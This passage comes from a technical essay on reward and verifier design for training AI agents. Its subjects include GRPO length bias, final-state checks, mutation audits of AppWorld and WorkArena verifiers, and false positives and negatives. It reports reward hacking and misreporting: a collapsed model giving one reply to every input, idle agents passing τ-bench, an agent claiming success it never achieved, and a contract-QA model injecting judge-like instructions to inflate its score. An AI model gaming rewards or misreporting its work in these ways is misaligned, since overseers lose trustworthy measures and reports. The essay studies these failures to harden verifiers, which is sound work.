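This does not show that his model wrote stubs. Nobody can tell from the averages, and that's the trouble with them. His argument for several components assumes that an exploit of one is expensive on the others, whereas five of these six are compatible with the same useless answer. (Whether to add components up or to make some of them conditions for the rest is a separate design choice, which a later section takes up.)

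### Why the quality score stayed flat

Basha's explanation is that the model didn't know the fixes. A 3-billion-parameter model can't write the correct procedure for resetting a network connection if it never learned that procedure, and GRPO won't teach it. He suggests retrieval or further training on networking documents as the next step.

But the redesign already included retrieval. The relevant article was in the prompt, along with the distractors, and Basha says the task was to find it and write an answer grounded in it. If the article contains the fix, the model needs to read it rather than remember it. Ignorance could still matter, for instance if the article assumes background that the model lacks, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

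The measure Basha used, ROUGE-L, is another. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *k* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the usual combined score is 2*k*/(*m* + *n*). For example, a reference for the invoice ticket could be this 16-word sentence: "Raise the database connection limit from 100 to 200 and confirm that the invoice page loads."

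| Answer | Words in common order | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set max_connections to 200, then check that invoices open." | 3 | 0.24 | Yes |
| The reference with 100 and 200 swapped | 14 | 0.88 | No |

A correct fix in the engineer's own words scores 0.24, not far above Basha's average of 0.181. An average that low could come from a model that is usually wrong, or from one that is often right but words its answers differently from the reference.

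The parsimony component may also have held the score down by rewarding short answers that lose points on another component. A 20-word answer can't score more than 0.33 against a 100-word reference, even if every word matches, because 2 × 20/120 is 0.33. Basha doesn't report the length of the reference answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The easiest way to find out is to have a network engineer mark a sample of the answers as working or not. If many of them would work, ROUGE-L is scoring good answers too low. If few would, the next experiment is to give the model only the relevant article, without the distractors. Better answers would show that the model had trouble choosing the article. Otherwise, the result would point to trouble reading or applying it. It would also help to run a much stronger model on the same prompts. If engineers accept its fixes and it still scores about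 0.2, the measure is limiting the score, and more knowledge won't raise it.

As I read the evidence, I would put the measure first, but a sample of even 30 marked answers would be more useful than any argument about it.

### One answer for every request

A second project from the same hackathon failed in a related way. *ExecAssist* (DevanshuDon, 2026) simulated an executive's inbox and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to answer emails and book meetings. One grader scored the quality of the email, another the scheduling and a third the handling of clashes. The email grader gave credit for polite phrases, a greeting, a closing and enough detail. Separate penalties applied to emails that were too short, too long or generic, and to bookings with missing details.

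The write-up *Teaching a 0.5B Model to Be an Executive Assistant* reports that the first training run made the model worse. Its score fell from 0.493 to 0.200 on easy tasks, from 0.348 to 0.200 on medium ones and from 0.331 to 0.186 on hard ones. DevanshuDon attributes this to the model settling on a single response that earned "exactly 0.2" whatever the input, although the hard tasks scored slightly lower. During training, the reward peaked at 0.397 within the first seven steps, then stayed at 0.14 for the remaining 38.

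GRPO can reinforce long, irrelevant answers even when better answers exist. Suppose four responses earn 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.05, and the mediocre response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect response would get in its place. If one of the other responses earns 0.4 instead, the mediocre one is still above the mean of 0.15, so it still becomes more likely. Once all the responses in a group are like this one, they earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

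The second run worked much better, with scores of 0.995, 0.745 and 0.737. But DevanshuDon had reloaded the original weights and changed four settings at once. He cut the learning rate to a fifth, made three passes through the data instead of one, sampled eight responses per group instead of four, and added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. He considers the drift penalty the critical change, and it may be, but the larger groups could also have helped. If the model gives a different response 2% of the time, a group of four contains at least one about 8% of the time, and a group of eight about 15%. The Manning chapter also shows that a drift penalty can contribute to collapse when rewards vanish and the penalty becomes the main training signal.

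The baselines are also noisy. The untrained model scored 0.493 on easy tasks before the first run and 0.345 before the second. On medium tasks, it scored 0.227 before the second run, barely above the collapsed model's 0.200.

Penalizing both short and long emails did not prevent the collapse. The email grader gives a greeting, a polite sentence and a closing the same score whether the sender wants a meeting or has cancelled one.

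### Where a preference for length comes from

Basha wrote his length reward by hand, but a scoring model can also lead training to favour long answers that nobody asked for. Liang, Li and colleagues trained a scorer with 150 million parameters on existing ratings of responses and used it to guide GRPO on long-form answers, where there's no simple test of correctness. A scorer like this may reward a correct fix that ROUGE-L misses, but it may also reward whatever else the raters tended to like.

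Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard way to train a scoring model on pairs of answers. If people preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, the loss is

−log σ(R(a) − R(b))

where *R* is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that people choose the answer that is 100 words longer 60% of the time, perhaps because it tends to contain more information, and that the scoring model has only learned to see length. It fits the data best when 100 extra words add 0.405 to the score, since σ(0.405) is 0.6. A policy that adds 1,000 words of padding then gains 4.05, and the scoring model predicts that people would prefer the padded answer 98% of the time. Nobody ever compared answers that far apart.

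Real scoring models respond to more than length, but *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the reward gained in training on human preferences. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model.

An engineer can subtract a fixed amount per word from the score, or train on pairs of answers with similar lengths. Subtraction also penalizes useful words. A resolution note that explains how to undo the change is longer than one that doesn't, and a fixed penalty per word lowers its score as much as if the instructions were padding.

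### How GRPO treats long failures

The training formula can introduce a length bias of its own, even if the reward ignores length. Leaving out the limits on how far one update can go, the original version of GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t A_i ρ_i,t

Here *G* is the number of runs in the group, |*o_i*| is the number of tokens the model wrote in run *i*, *A_i* is the run's advantage, and ρ_i,t is the new probability of token *t* divided by its old probability. Dividing by |*o_i*| gives each token a weight of *A_i*/|*o_i*|.

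In the invoice ticket example, the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each failed run has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing this by the run's length gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token failure and −0.00058, a tenth as much, in a 1,000-token failure. Training therefore discourages the wording of a long failure less than that of a short one. Among successes, it favors short runs, because their tokens are each reinforced more strongly. An agent that fails most of its tickets learns from many more failures than successes, so its runs can grow longer without getting better.

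*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. It removes the division by the run's own length and the division by the standard deviation:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L) Σ_t (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ρ_i,t

The constant *L* is the same for every run, and common software sets it to the maximum length. With *L* = 1,000, each token in either failed run now has a weight of −0.00025. In experiments, the correction shortened outputs, particularly wrong ones, while maintaining performance on mathematics.

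Dr. GRPO stops the formula from favouring long failures, but it would not have fixed Basha's first model, because his reward counted the essays as successes. He names Dr. GRPO as the objective when he discusses the loss in his later run. Wolfe's *GRPO++* calls GRPO deceptively simple and surveys many other repairs to it, but choosing among them can't make up for a reward that gives high scores to the wrong text.

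### What length controls cost

Most training software stops an output at a maximum length. An answer that runs into the limit usually earns nothing, because the final line is missing, even if everything up to that point was sound. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, compared two ways to handle such outputs in mathematics training. The first leaves them out of the update. The second introduces a penalty gradually as the output approaches the limit:

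- no penalty up to 16,384 tokens;
- a penalty that grows in a straight line from 0 to 1 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens;
- a penalty of 1 beyond that.

Under the gradual penalty, an output of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the middle range, loses 0.5 from its reward. Leaving truncated answers out of training raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 30% to 36%. After another change had brought it to 38%, the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The changes were added one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

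A limit of 16,384 tokens only catches runaway outputs. Rewarding brevity at every length is riskier, because a model can shorten its work by skipping a check. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) compares each answer's length with the others in its group. The shortest answer gets a bonus of 0.5, the longest loses 0.5, and the rest fall in between according to their length. Wrong answers can receive the deduction but never the bonus, so a wrong answer like "Restarted it." would gain nothing from being short. The team still found that the length penalty could slow early training, and phased it in later.

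Basha's results fit the view that brevity is easy to teach. Parsimony rose from 0.25 to 0.94 in roughly 30 steps, while resolution quality hardly changed. Brevity could still have made the answers worse, because a resolution score of 0.16 has little room to fall and a missing safety check would barely lower ROUGE-L.

For an agent that uses tools, length also includes the number of actions. *TRIAGE* (2026) assigns credit by type of step instead of penalising length. On completed runs, its agents needed 10.4% fewer turns than under GRPO in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 14.8% fewer in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Fewer turns are an improvement if the agent stops repeating itself, but an agent working on an IT ticket could also save a turn by skipping the query that would reveal the real cause.

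### What a relevance check has to test

A length rule gives the same score to any two texts of the same length. If Basha had written his condition correctly, a 300-character paragraph about George Lucas would have earned the maximum score. Changing the length limits or smoothing the reward curve doesn't fix this, because the score still doesn't depend on the ticket.

Engineers can therefore first test any text reward by swapping the tickets. They score each answer against its own ticket, then against all the others, and subtract the second average from the first. If a model gives the same answer to every ticket, the difference is exactly zero. For the stub that earns 5.0 on Basha's components, at most one point depends on the ticket, and only because another ticket's prompt might contain different articles. The test requires no labels beyond those the reward already uses, and engineers could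 have used it to catch the collapsed email model as soon as its answers stopped varying.

A positive difference doesn't show that an answer solves the problem, though. An answer that only copies the ticket's first sentence matches its own ticket better than any other. Rewards based on shared keywords or similar meaning have this weakness because they give high scores to answers that repeat the complaint.

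A harder test uses pairs of tickets with the same complaint but different causes. For example, finance staff report in both tickets that the invoice page hangs, but the logs show that somebody lowered the connection limit in the first case and that a disk was full in the second. The reward function should pass a good answer to the first ticket and fail that same answer when it is given for the second.

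| Answer to the first ticket | Length from 200 to 400 | Shares words with the ticket | Fits this ticket but not its twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 characters on Star Wars | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The complaint, restated in 300 characters | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Restarted the invoice service", padded to 300 characters | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The lowered limit and how to raise it, in 300 characters | Pass | Pass | Pass |
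| The same fix in 120 characters | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The third row is the hardest for an ordinary check to catch. The restart is on topic and a knowledge base article recommends it, so it passes both a relevance check and a citation check. Only the logs show that it doesn't apply. The checker needs the cause of the problem in each ticket and the action that addresses it, and it has to accept any wording that states both. A program can do this if the agent enters the cause and the action in separate fields. If the agent writes free text, a person or a language-model judge has to check it, and judges favor particular wording.

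Even the answers in the last two rows don't prove that the agent changed the connection limit. An agent can name the right cause, cite the right article and write that it raised the limit without having done so.

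## Checking the final state of the system

After the run, a program can read the connection limit from the database to check whether the agent raised it. Because the program ignores what the agent reports, a run that claims a repair without making one gets no reward. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) describe a model that had to collect files in a shared hub. It called the wrong interface, received empty responses and still reported success, but it failed the check. The hard part is deciding which records to compare and what to compare them with.

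### What must change and what must not

A correct run meets two conditions. The postcondition lists the changes that the task requires, and the frame condition requires that nothing else changes.

| Part of the system | Postcondition | Frame condition |
|---|---|---|
| Database settings | Connection limit is 200 | Every other setting is as before |
| The ticket | Closed, with one resolution note | Requester and priority are as before |
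| Other tickets | None | No ticket added, edited or deleted |
| Invoices | The page loads | No invoice added, edited or deleted |

An agent that raises the limit and also doubles the database's memory allowance meets the postcondition but violates the frame condition. An agent that adds the same resolution note twice does too, because the second copy is an unrequested change.

A correct action can cause changes that the agent didn't request. The ticket system updates a timestamp whenever anyone saves a record, and it may also change other records automatically. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated business system in which assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes the equipment's priority, and the tool's response doesn't mention it. A frame condition that forbids every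 unlisted change would fail a correct run in that system. Engineers can avoid this by running a known correct solution and listing every change the system makes as a result.

### Scoring the difference between two snapshots

Pysklo and colleagues built a general version of this check for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their program copies every table before and after the run and computes three sets:

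- added = records that exist only afterwards;
- deleted = records that existed only before;
- modified = records with the same identifier but different contents.

The task's author then writes assertions about these sets. Each assertion specifies a kind of change, a table, the required field values, and the expected number of matching records. A separate list gives the fields to ignore, such as update times. The task fails if the program finds any change that no assertion covers, unless the change affects only ignored fields.

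Let *clean* be 1 if there are no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

pass = clean × (1 if every assertion holds, otherwise 0)

score = clean × (number of assertions that hold)

Suppose the invoice ticket has four assertions. An agent that satisfies three of them and changes nothing else scores 3 out of 4 but does not pass. If it also edits somebody else's ticket, it scores 0. The best model in the comparison scored 88.1% of the available points but passed only 76% of the tasks.

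Giving zero for any side effect is simple and makes it hard for a policy to offset damage with credit for completed work, but it penalizes a misplaced label as heavily as a deleted folder. A policy that always makes some small unrequested change would also score 0 on every run and get no training signal for the work it did correctly.

The expected count in each assertion guards against duplicates, but counts alone are a poor substitute for comparing the records. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited a task in which an agent loads customer transactions into a database. The evaluator compared five totals but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

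### An audit with deliberately damaged runs

Software engineers judge a set of tests by putting faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch, a technique called mutation testing. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied it to the verifiers of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages. WorkArena consists of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for IT tickets. (Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, so he has an interest in the subject.)

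Abrich makes one edit by hand to the benchmark's reference solution, removing some of the work, changing a value or adding something nobody asked for. The edited solution then runs through the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate check inspects the application's end state before the original verifier grades the run. A pass from the verifier counts as a false positive only if the end-state check confirms the damage. Without that rule, harmless edits would inflate the count, because repeating some actions has no further effect.

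| Edit | AppWorld: runs graded | Passed | WorkArena: runs graded | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work missing or wrong | 168 | 0 | 93 | 9, all harmless |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 39, of which 6 confirmed false positives | 36 | 36, all confirmed false positives |
| Correct run for a nearly identical task | 43 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Both verifiers were good at checking the postcondition. The nine harmless passes came from runs that left out a field whose default value was already correct. The tasks in the last row differed from the graded task in only one detail, such as the amount or the recipient, and the verifiers still rejected all 118 runs. Every confirmed false positive violated the frame condition.

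**Duplicates in AppWorld.** The edit repeated the last action that writes data in each of 48 tasks, which came from 16 templates with three variants each. In 33 of the 39 passes, the repeat added no write to AppWorld's change counters. Those passes remain unconfirmed because the counters don't show whether the stored values were the same. The other six passes covered all three variants of two templates.

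In one template, the agent sends payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests and the edited run sends four, so one colleague gets the same bill twice. The tests file each new request under its recipient's name, so the duplicate goes into the same entry as the original. In the other template, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests compare sets of songs, so a repeated song counts once.

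Abrich added one assertion to a copy of each template's tests, requiring the exact number of new requests or songs. The repaired tests rejected all six edited runs and passed all six correct ones. He also tried them on 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, and all 13 passed again. But in one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody had requested. The repaired tests missed this as the original ones had, because the added assertion checks only the number of new requests or songs.

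WorkArena tries to enforce a frame condition. Its form verifier reads the saved values of the requested fields and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any others. If the script detects a change, it sets a flag, and the run earns a reward of 0. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag.

Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with a correct run and one that also filled in an extra field. Only 36 pairs were complete and valid, covering 12 fields across incident and change request forms. Of the rest, 27 failed a configuration check because the hardware form gets a new serial number each time, and 21 stopped at a field that was hidden, read-only or disabled. When the verifier graded the runs once, after submission, it passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs.

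BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, can also call the verifier after each step, so Abrich repeated the test with a check after every field entry.

| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Rejected |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | Rejected |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | Passed |

The likely cause is that a browser reports a new choice in a drop-down menu immediately, but reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves the field. If the agent edits a text field last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the page load erases the flag before the verifier can read it. Readings taken just before submission fit this explanation, since the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others. But the flag survived submission in two runs that changed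 an incident's category, and the verifier rejected both. A repaired copy that stores the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

These results don't show how often the verifiers err. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so he looked where he expected to find errors. Variants of one template nearly always got the same verdict, so six false positives are closer to two independent findings. In AppWorld, he tried only one kind of unrequested change. In nine WorkArena runs, his own test code overwrote the serial number that the verifier expected. He counted all nine as confirmed false positives, but withdrew them after reading his code and finding the fault.

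### What training does with a missed side effect

The payment tasks are in AppWorld's released training set of 90 tasks. Abrich names three published methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, whose papers each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks. In CANOPY, the reward is 1 if every test passes. In Entropy-Preserving RL, it is the share of tests that pass, and ProCredit adds a bonus for making initially failing tests pass. A run with a duplicate request passes all four tests, as the correct run does, so it gets the maximum reward under all three formulas. The song-queue tasks are in a different set, which several methods use to choose which model version to keep.

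Suppose a group of four runs contains one correct run, one that earns the maximum reward despite sending a duplicate, and two failures. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages under GRPO are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes both rewarded runs more likely by the same amount. It therefore doesn't push a policy that never sends duplicates towards sending them, but it also doesn't correct a policy that already does.

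A verifier that ignores duplicates can reward an agent for creating them if repetition makes success more likely. Suppose 10% of billing requests fail without an error message. An agent that sends each request once succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that always sends it twice gets at least one bill through 99% of the time, but both go through 81% of the time. The second agent earns a higher average reward, even though exactly one bill goes through only 18% of the time. An agent that checks before resending could also reach 99% without any duplicates, but it would earn the same average reward as the agent that sends everything twice.

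Agents repeat such requests even in unedited runs. In AppWorld's published baseline runs from 2024, 249 runs created a payment request, and 29 of them repeated the call with identical contents. Six of the 29 left two identical new requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so no duplicate earned an undeserved pass. Nine failed partly because a test required exactly one new request. But those tasks come from templates other than the two faulty ones, and Abrich trained no policy, so nobody yet knows whether training on the faulty templates increases duplicates.

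Abrich cites a 2025 study in which Vattikonda and colleagues used GRPO on 24 WorkArena tasks, including the incident and change-request forms. They don't say whether the rewards came from a check after every step. Going by Abrich's results, some runs with an unrequested text entry would have earned full reward either way.

### Passing by doing nothing

In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and changes the company's database. The score depends on whether the database ends in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain a required piece of text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the shop tasks.

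A check of the final database can pass an agent that did nothing, because the right response to some requests is to change nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking, see that no refund is due and tell the customer. The database should stay unchanged, but it would also stay unchanged if the agent never answered. Requiring certain text in the agent's replies helps only if that text is hard to produce by accident. If the text is as short as "4", an agent can pass by sending the customer all the data it can find.

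The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), divides its criteria into database checks, information the agent must convey, actions it must take and statements in ordinary language. Part of the problem remained, because each task specifies which criteria count. In their *Veritas* audit, Zhang and colleagues ran deliberately wrong attempts at 146 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks.

| What the verifier did | Tasks |
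|---|---|
| Passed correct runs and caught every wrong one | 89 |
| Rejected an idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Could not tell an idle agent from a correct one in the database | 24 |

On 23 of the 24 tasks in the last row, nothing else counted toward the score either, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. All 23 are among the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the verifier caught only 53% of near-misses on average, where a near-miss is a run with one required step missing or one value slightly off.

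When the agent should refuse a refund, the reward still trains the policy to leave the database alone, because a run that issues the refund earns 0. But it doesn't train the policy to answer the customer, because a polite explanation and silence both earn 1.

The simplest precaution is to run an idle agent on every task and inspect any task it passes. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, compares agents with a run that has the same schedule of faults but in which nobody acts. It also credits a repair only if the agent completes it before the benchmark removes the fault. Otherwise an agent could be rewarded for the benchmark's own cleanup.

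These weaknesses concern the postcondition. τ-bench's design may handle the frame condition better than its reputation suggests. Pysklo and colleagues write that it doesn't check unrelated records, but Abrich describes it as comparing the database with a goal state and suggests the same approach for other benchmarks. He also cites Sun (2026), who damaged correct final states in three benchmarks. The checks missed ten harmful changes, all in ToolSandbox and none in τ²-bench.

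### Test runs for the invoice ticket

Zhang and colleagues use a small set of runs whose correctness they know in advance, and a company could do the same before it trains on a ticket. The examples below are invented. The last two add the kinds of damage that Abrich found.

| Run | Right verdict | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference repair | Pass | The verifier or the environment is broken |
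| No action at all | Fail | The task starts in a state that already passes |
| Limit raised to 190 instead of 200 | Fail | The check accepts any increase |
| Limit raised, ticket left open | Fail | The check covers only the database |
| The reference repair plus an extra log query | Pass | The check compares actions instead of outcomes |
| The reference repair plus a changed memory setting | Fail | Nothing checks the other settings |
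| The reference repair with the note saved twice | Fail | Nothing counts the notes |

(The third row assumes that the ticket asks for 200. If any limit that stops the errors is acceptable, 190 might be a correct answer.)

They then delete one check at a time from the verifier. Each deletion should change the verdict on at least one run. If it doesn't, the runs aren't testing that check. They also repeat everything three times and settle any surprising verdict by hand, because the test run itself may be wrong.

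Even carefully written verifiers fail some of these tests. DeepSWE is a collection of programming tasks with handwritten verifiers, which Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest they examined. When they removed one block of changes at a time from each correct solution, at least one of the incomplete solutions still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

Accepting near-misses can stall training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals, using a verifier that also accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass. Almost every run then earned the same reward, and accuracy plateaued below the level reached with an exact verifier.

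### Correct work that fails

A false negative is a correct run that the verifier rejects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% the evaluator had rejected acceptable work, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. On WebArena, a web benchmark that compares answers with a reference text, an agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts it had to find. WorkArena's checks on stored records produced no wrong verdicts in a sample of 24. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a verifier whose failure verdicts were wrong 12% of the time would still show no errors in about one in 20 samples of that size.

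The code that starts the check can also cause false negatives. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower on τ-bench's airline tasks than an agent built for that benchmark. τ-bench computes a reward only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. As a result, only 51% of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the runs, the agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed.

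Much of that gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where an idle agent would also have passed. But in 23 of the ungraded runs, the agent correctly made a required change but received a score of 0. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error. As of 3 November 2026, the page listed the agent's scores as a lower bound, but the recorded figures were unchanged and τ-bench's maintainers had not replied to the report.

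Liu also found that updating a verifier can change the results of old runs. Release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench altered the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, and regrading 800 saved runs reversed 77 verdicts, some in each direction. On telecom tasks, the regrading software misread four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software reported no error. If a company updates its verifier halfway through training, the reward will change even if the policy has not.

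Repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, also raised some pass rates and lowered others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after the repairs. On another task, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old verifier had been passing wrong answers. A broken setup had left it with nothing to compare them against.

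**What false negatives do to training.** Let ρ₋ be the share of correct runs that the verifier rejects and ρ₊ the share of wrong runs that it accepts. A correct run then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong run earns ρ₊. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

With ρ₋ = 0.2 and ρ₊ = 0.05, J is 0.75, so the reward separates good runs from bad ones three quarters as strongly as an accurate verifier would. If J is 0, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, training favours bad runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors of this kind mostly slow learning but can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

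When a verifier wrongly rejects successful runs, hard tickets lose the most training signal. If a policy solves a ticket 5% of the time and the verifier rejects a fifth of its successes at random, the share of groups of four runs with no rewarded run rises from 81% to 85%. *TinyV* (2025) measures this loss in mathematics.

False positives appear to do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on writing code in which two verifiers had the same J of 0.3. Training reached a score of 20.8 with an accurate verifier, 16.0 with the verifier that mostly rejected correct programs, and 14.6 with the one that mostly accepted wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject correct answers that used a common formula format. The models dropped that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing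 the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

The reassuring result depends on the model having an equally good alternative to the rejected format, which an IT agent may not have. Suppose the verifier accepts only a higher connection limit, but on some tickets the better repair is to fix an application that is failing to release its connections. Training would then teach the agent to raise the limit every time, and further training would not undo this.

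Rechecking rejected runs can recover some that were wrongly rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a fast rule-based checker for mathematics and sends only the answers it rejects to a small language model. This second check can't remove any false positives, and it adds new ones whenever the model wrongly overturns a rejection. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a stricter procedure for sorting failed τ-bench runs. A reviewer blames the benchmark only if the agent obeyed the written policy, reasonably met the customer's request, and a fault in the task best explains the failure.

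Letting a language model write the verifier tends to add false negatives. Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to write verifiers and tested it on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. With missing verdicts counted as errors, its verifiers rejected 97% of idle runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### A query reward at an insurance company

Scale, a company that trains models for other businesses, reports a rare example of such rewards on private company data in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025). It trained models to turn an insurer's questions about its finances into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The reward compared the result of the model's query with the correct result. These queries don't change the database, so the returned data serve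 as the final state.

Experts wrote 506 examples. After training with GRPO, the best model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly. The strongest untrained model in the comparison was much larger and answered 21.9% correctly. The comparison included only models that the team could host itself, because the data could not leave the insurer's control.

Two preparation steps would matter for almost any state check. Many queries used functions such as the current date on a database of historical records, so the right answer to a question about "last month" would have changed from day to day. The team replaced all such functions with one fixed date. It also checked whether each prompt contained enough information to write the correct query, because otherwise some tasks would have earned 0 no matter how good the model was.

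Comparing results avoids rejecting a correct query for being written differently, but it can reward a wrong query that happens to return the right rows. A query for unpaid invoices that forgets to exclude cancelled ones will pass if the test data contain no cancelled invoices. Running each query on a second copy of the data that includes a cancelled invoice would expose the mistake.

### What the stored records leave out

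A comparison of two snapshots misses anything that the agent did and then undid. An agent could give itself administrator rights, raise the limit and remove the rights again, and the final state would be identical to that of a proper repair. Gao and colleagues, who used the business simulation mentioned above, therefore multiply the result by a check on every action:

J(τ) = C(τ) × P(s₀, a₀) × P(s₁, a₁) × …

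Here *C* is 1 if the run τ reached the goal or correctly recognised that the task could not be done safely, and each *P* is 1 if the action obeyed company policy in the state where the agent took it. A single forbidden action makes the product 0. (If the agent can change the records that these checks read, none of this helps, a problem that a later section takes up.)

A working service also doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. Benchmarks for IT operations therefore often score the diagnosis and the repair separately. *SREGym* (2026) checks the repair by the success rate of user requests and the condition of the servers. To grade the diagnosis, it gives a language model the true cause and nine yes-or-no questions. This replaces the usual method of comparing the agent's answer with a fixed label, which often failed agents that named the right cause in other words. According to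 the same paper, ITBench, another benchmark for IT agents, compares the diagnosis with a map of how the fault spread through the system, which requires experts to annotate each incident in detail.

Database records are even less able to show whether an explanation is useful. The second task in Scale's report shows what can happen when a model has to judge it. Chan and colleagues trained agents to answer lawyers' questions about contracts, and a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The trained model learned to earn a high reward by ending its answer with a line that looked like part of the judge's instructions and declared the question unanswerable. Between steps 100 and 300, its accuracy rose from 71% to 90% according to the original judge, but fell from 56% to 32% according to a judge with a more careful prompt. GPT-5, which had not trained against either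 judge, scored 76% with the original prompt and 73% with the new one, so the new judge was not simply stricter with every model.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent had grounds for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) points out that two agents get the same credit for the same correct diagnosis, even if one found the observations that link the symptom to its cause and the other skipped them. If an agent guesses that the connection limit caused a complaint and happens to be right, the same guess would fail on the next ticket if a full disk caused the same complaint. To reward the agent for querying the logs, engineers have to score the steps of the run.

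## Rewards for intermediate steps and sums of several rewards

A process reward gives credit for intermediate steps, such as querying the logs before changing a setting, as well as for the outcome. It provides a training signal on tickets that the policy almost never solves, but it also creates more ways to earn reward without solving the ticket. Most designs combine several rewards into one number, and the combination can cancel a penalty or give a useless run a positive total.

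### The case for paying for steps

Outcome rewards are rare in long tasks, and a group without a success teaches nothing, even if one of the failed runs found the lowered connection limit and the others never opened the logs. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, give an example from a difficult command-line task. They scored a model at four points in its training. It failed the first three times, so the outcome reward was the same each time, but the share of workflow stages it completed rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The fourth version solved the task. (They picked this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often stage scores predict later success.)

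An outcome reward also scores a lucky run as highly as a careful one. *Building an OpenEnv-compliant incident triage environment for RL* (Bera, 2026), an unreviewed hackathon post, compares two runs that reach the same correct diagnosis. One follows the evidence for five steps and pages the on-call engineer before proposing a rollback. The other takes 18 steps, queries every service three times, pages nobody and finds the answer by chance. Bera says his step-by-step grading gives the second run about a third of the first one's reward.

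*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's platform for building simulated workplaces, with a customer support agent as the example. It reports that under outcome-only rewards, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of rewarded episodes and fabricated something in about 3.8% of episodes. These figures would be a strong argument for checking more than the outcome, but the section cited for the analysis contains no sample size or method, and the paper reports no training results.

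### Repeated steps and potential-based shaping

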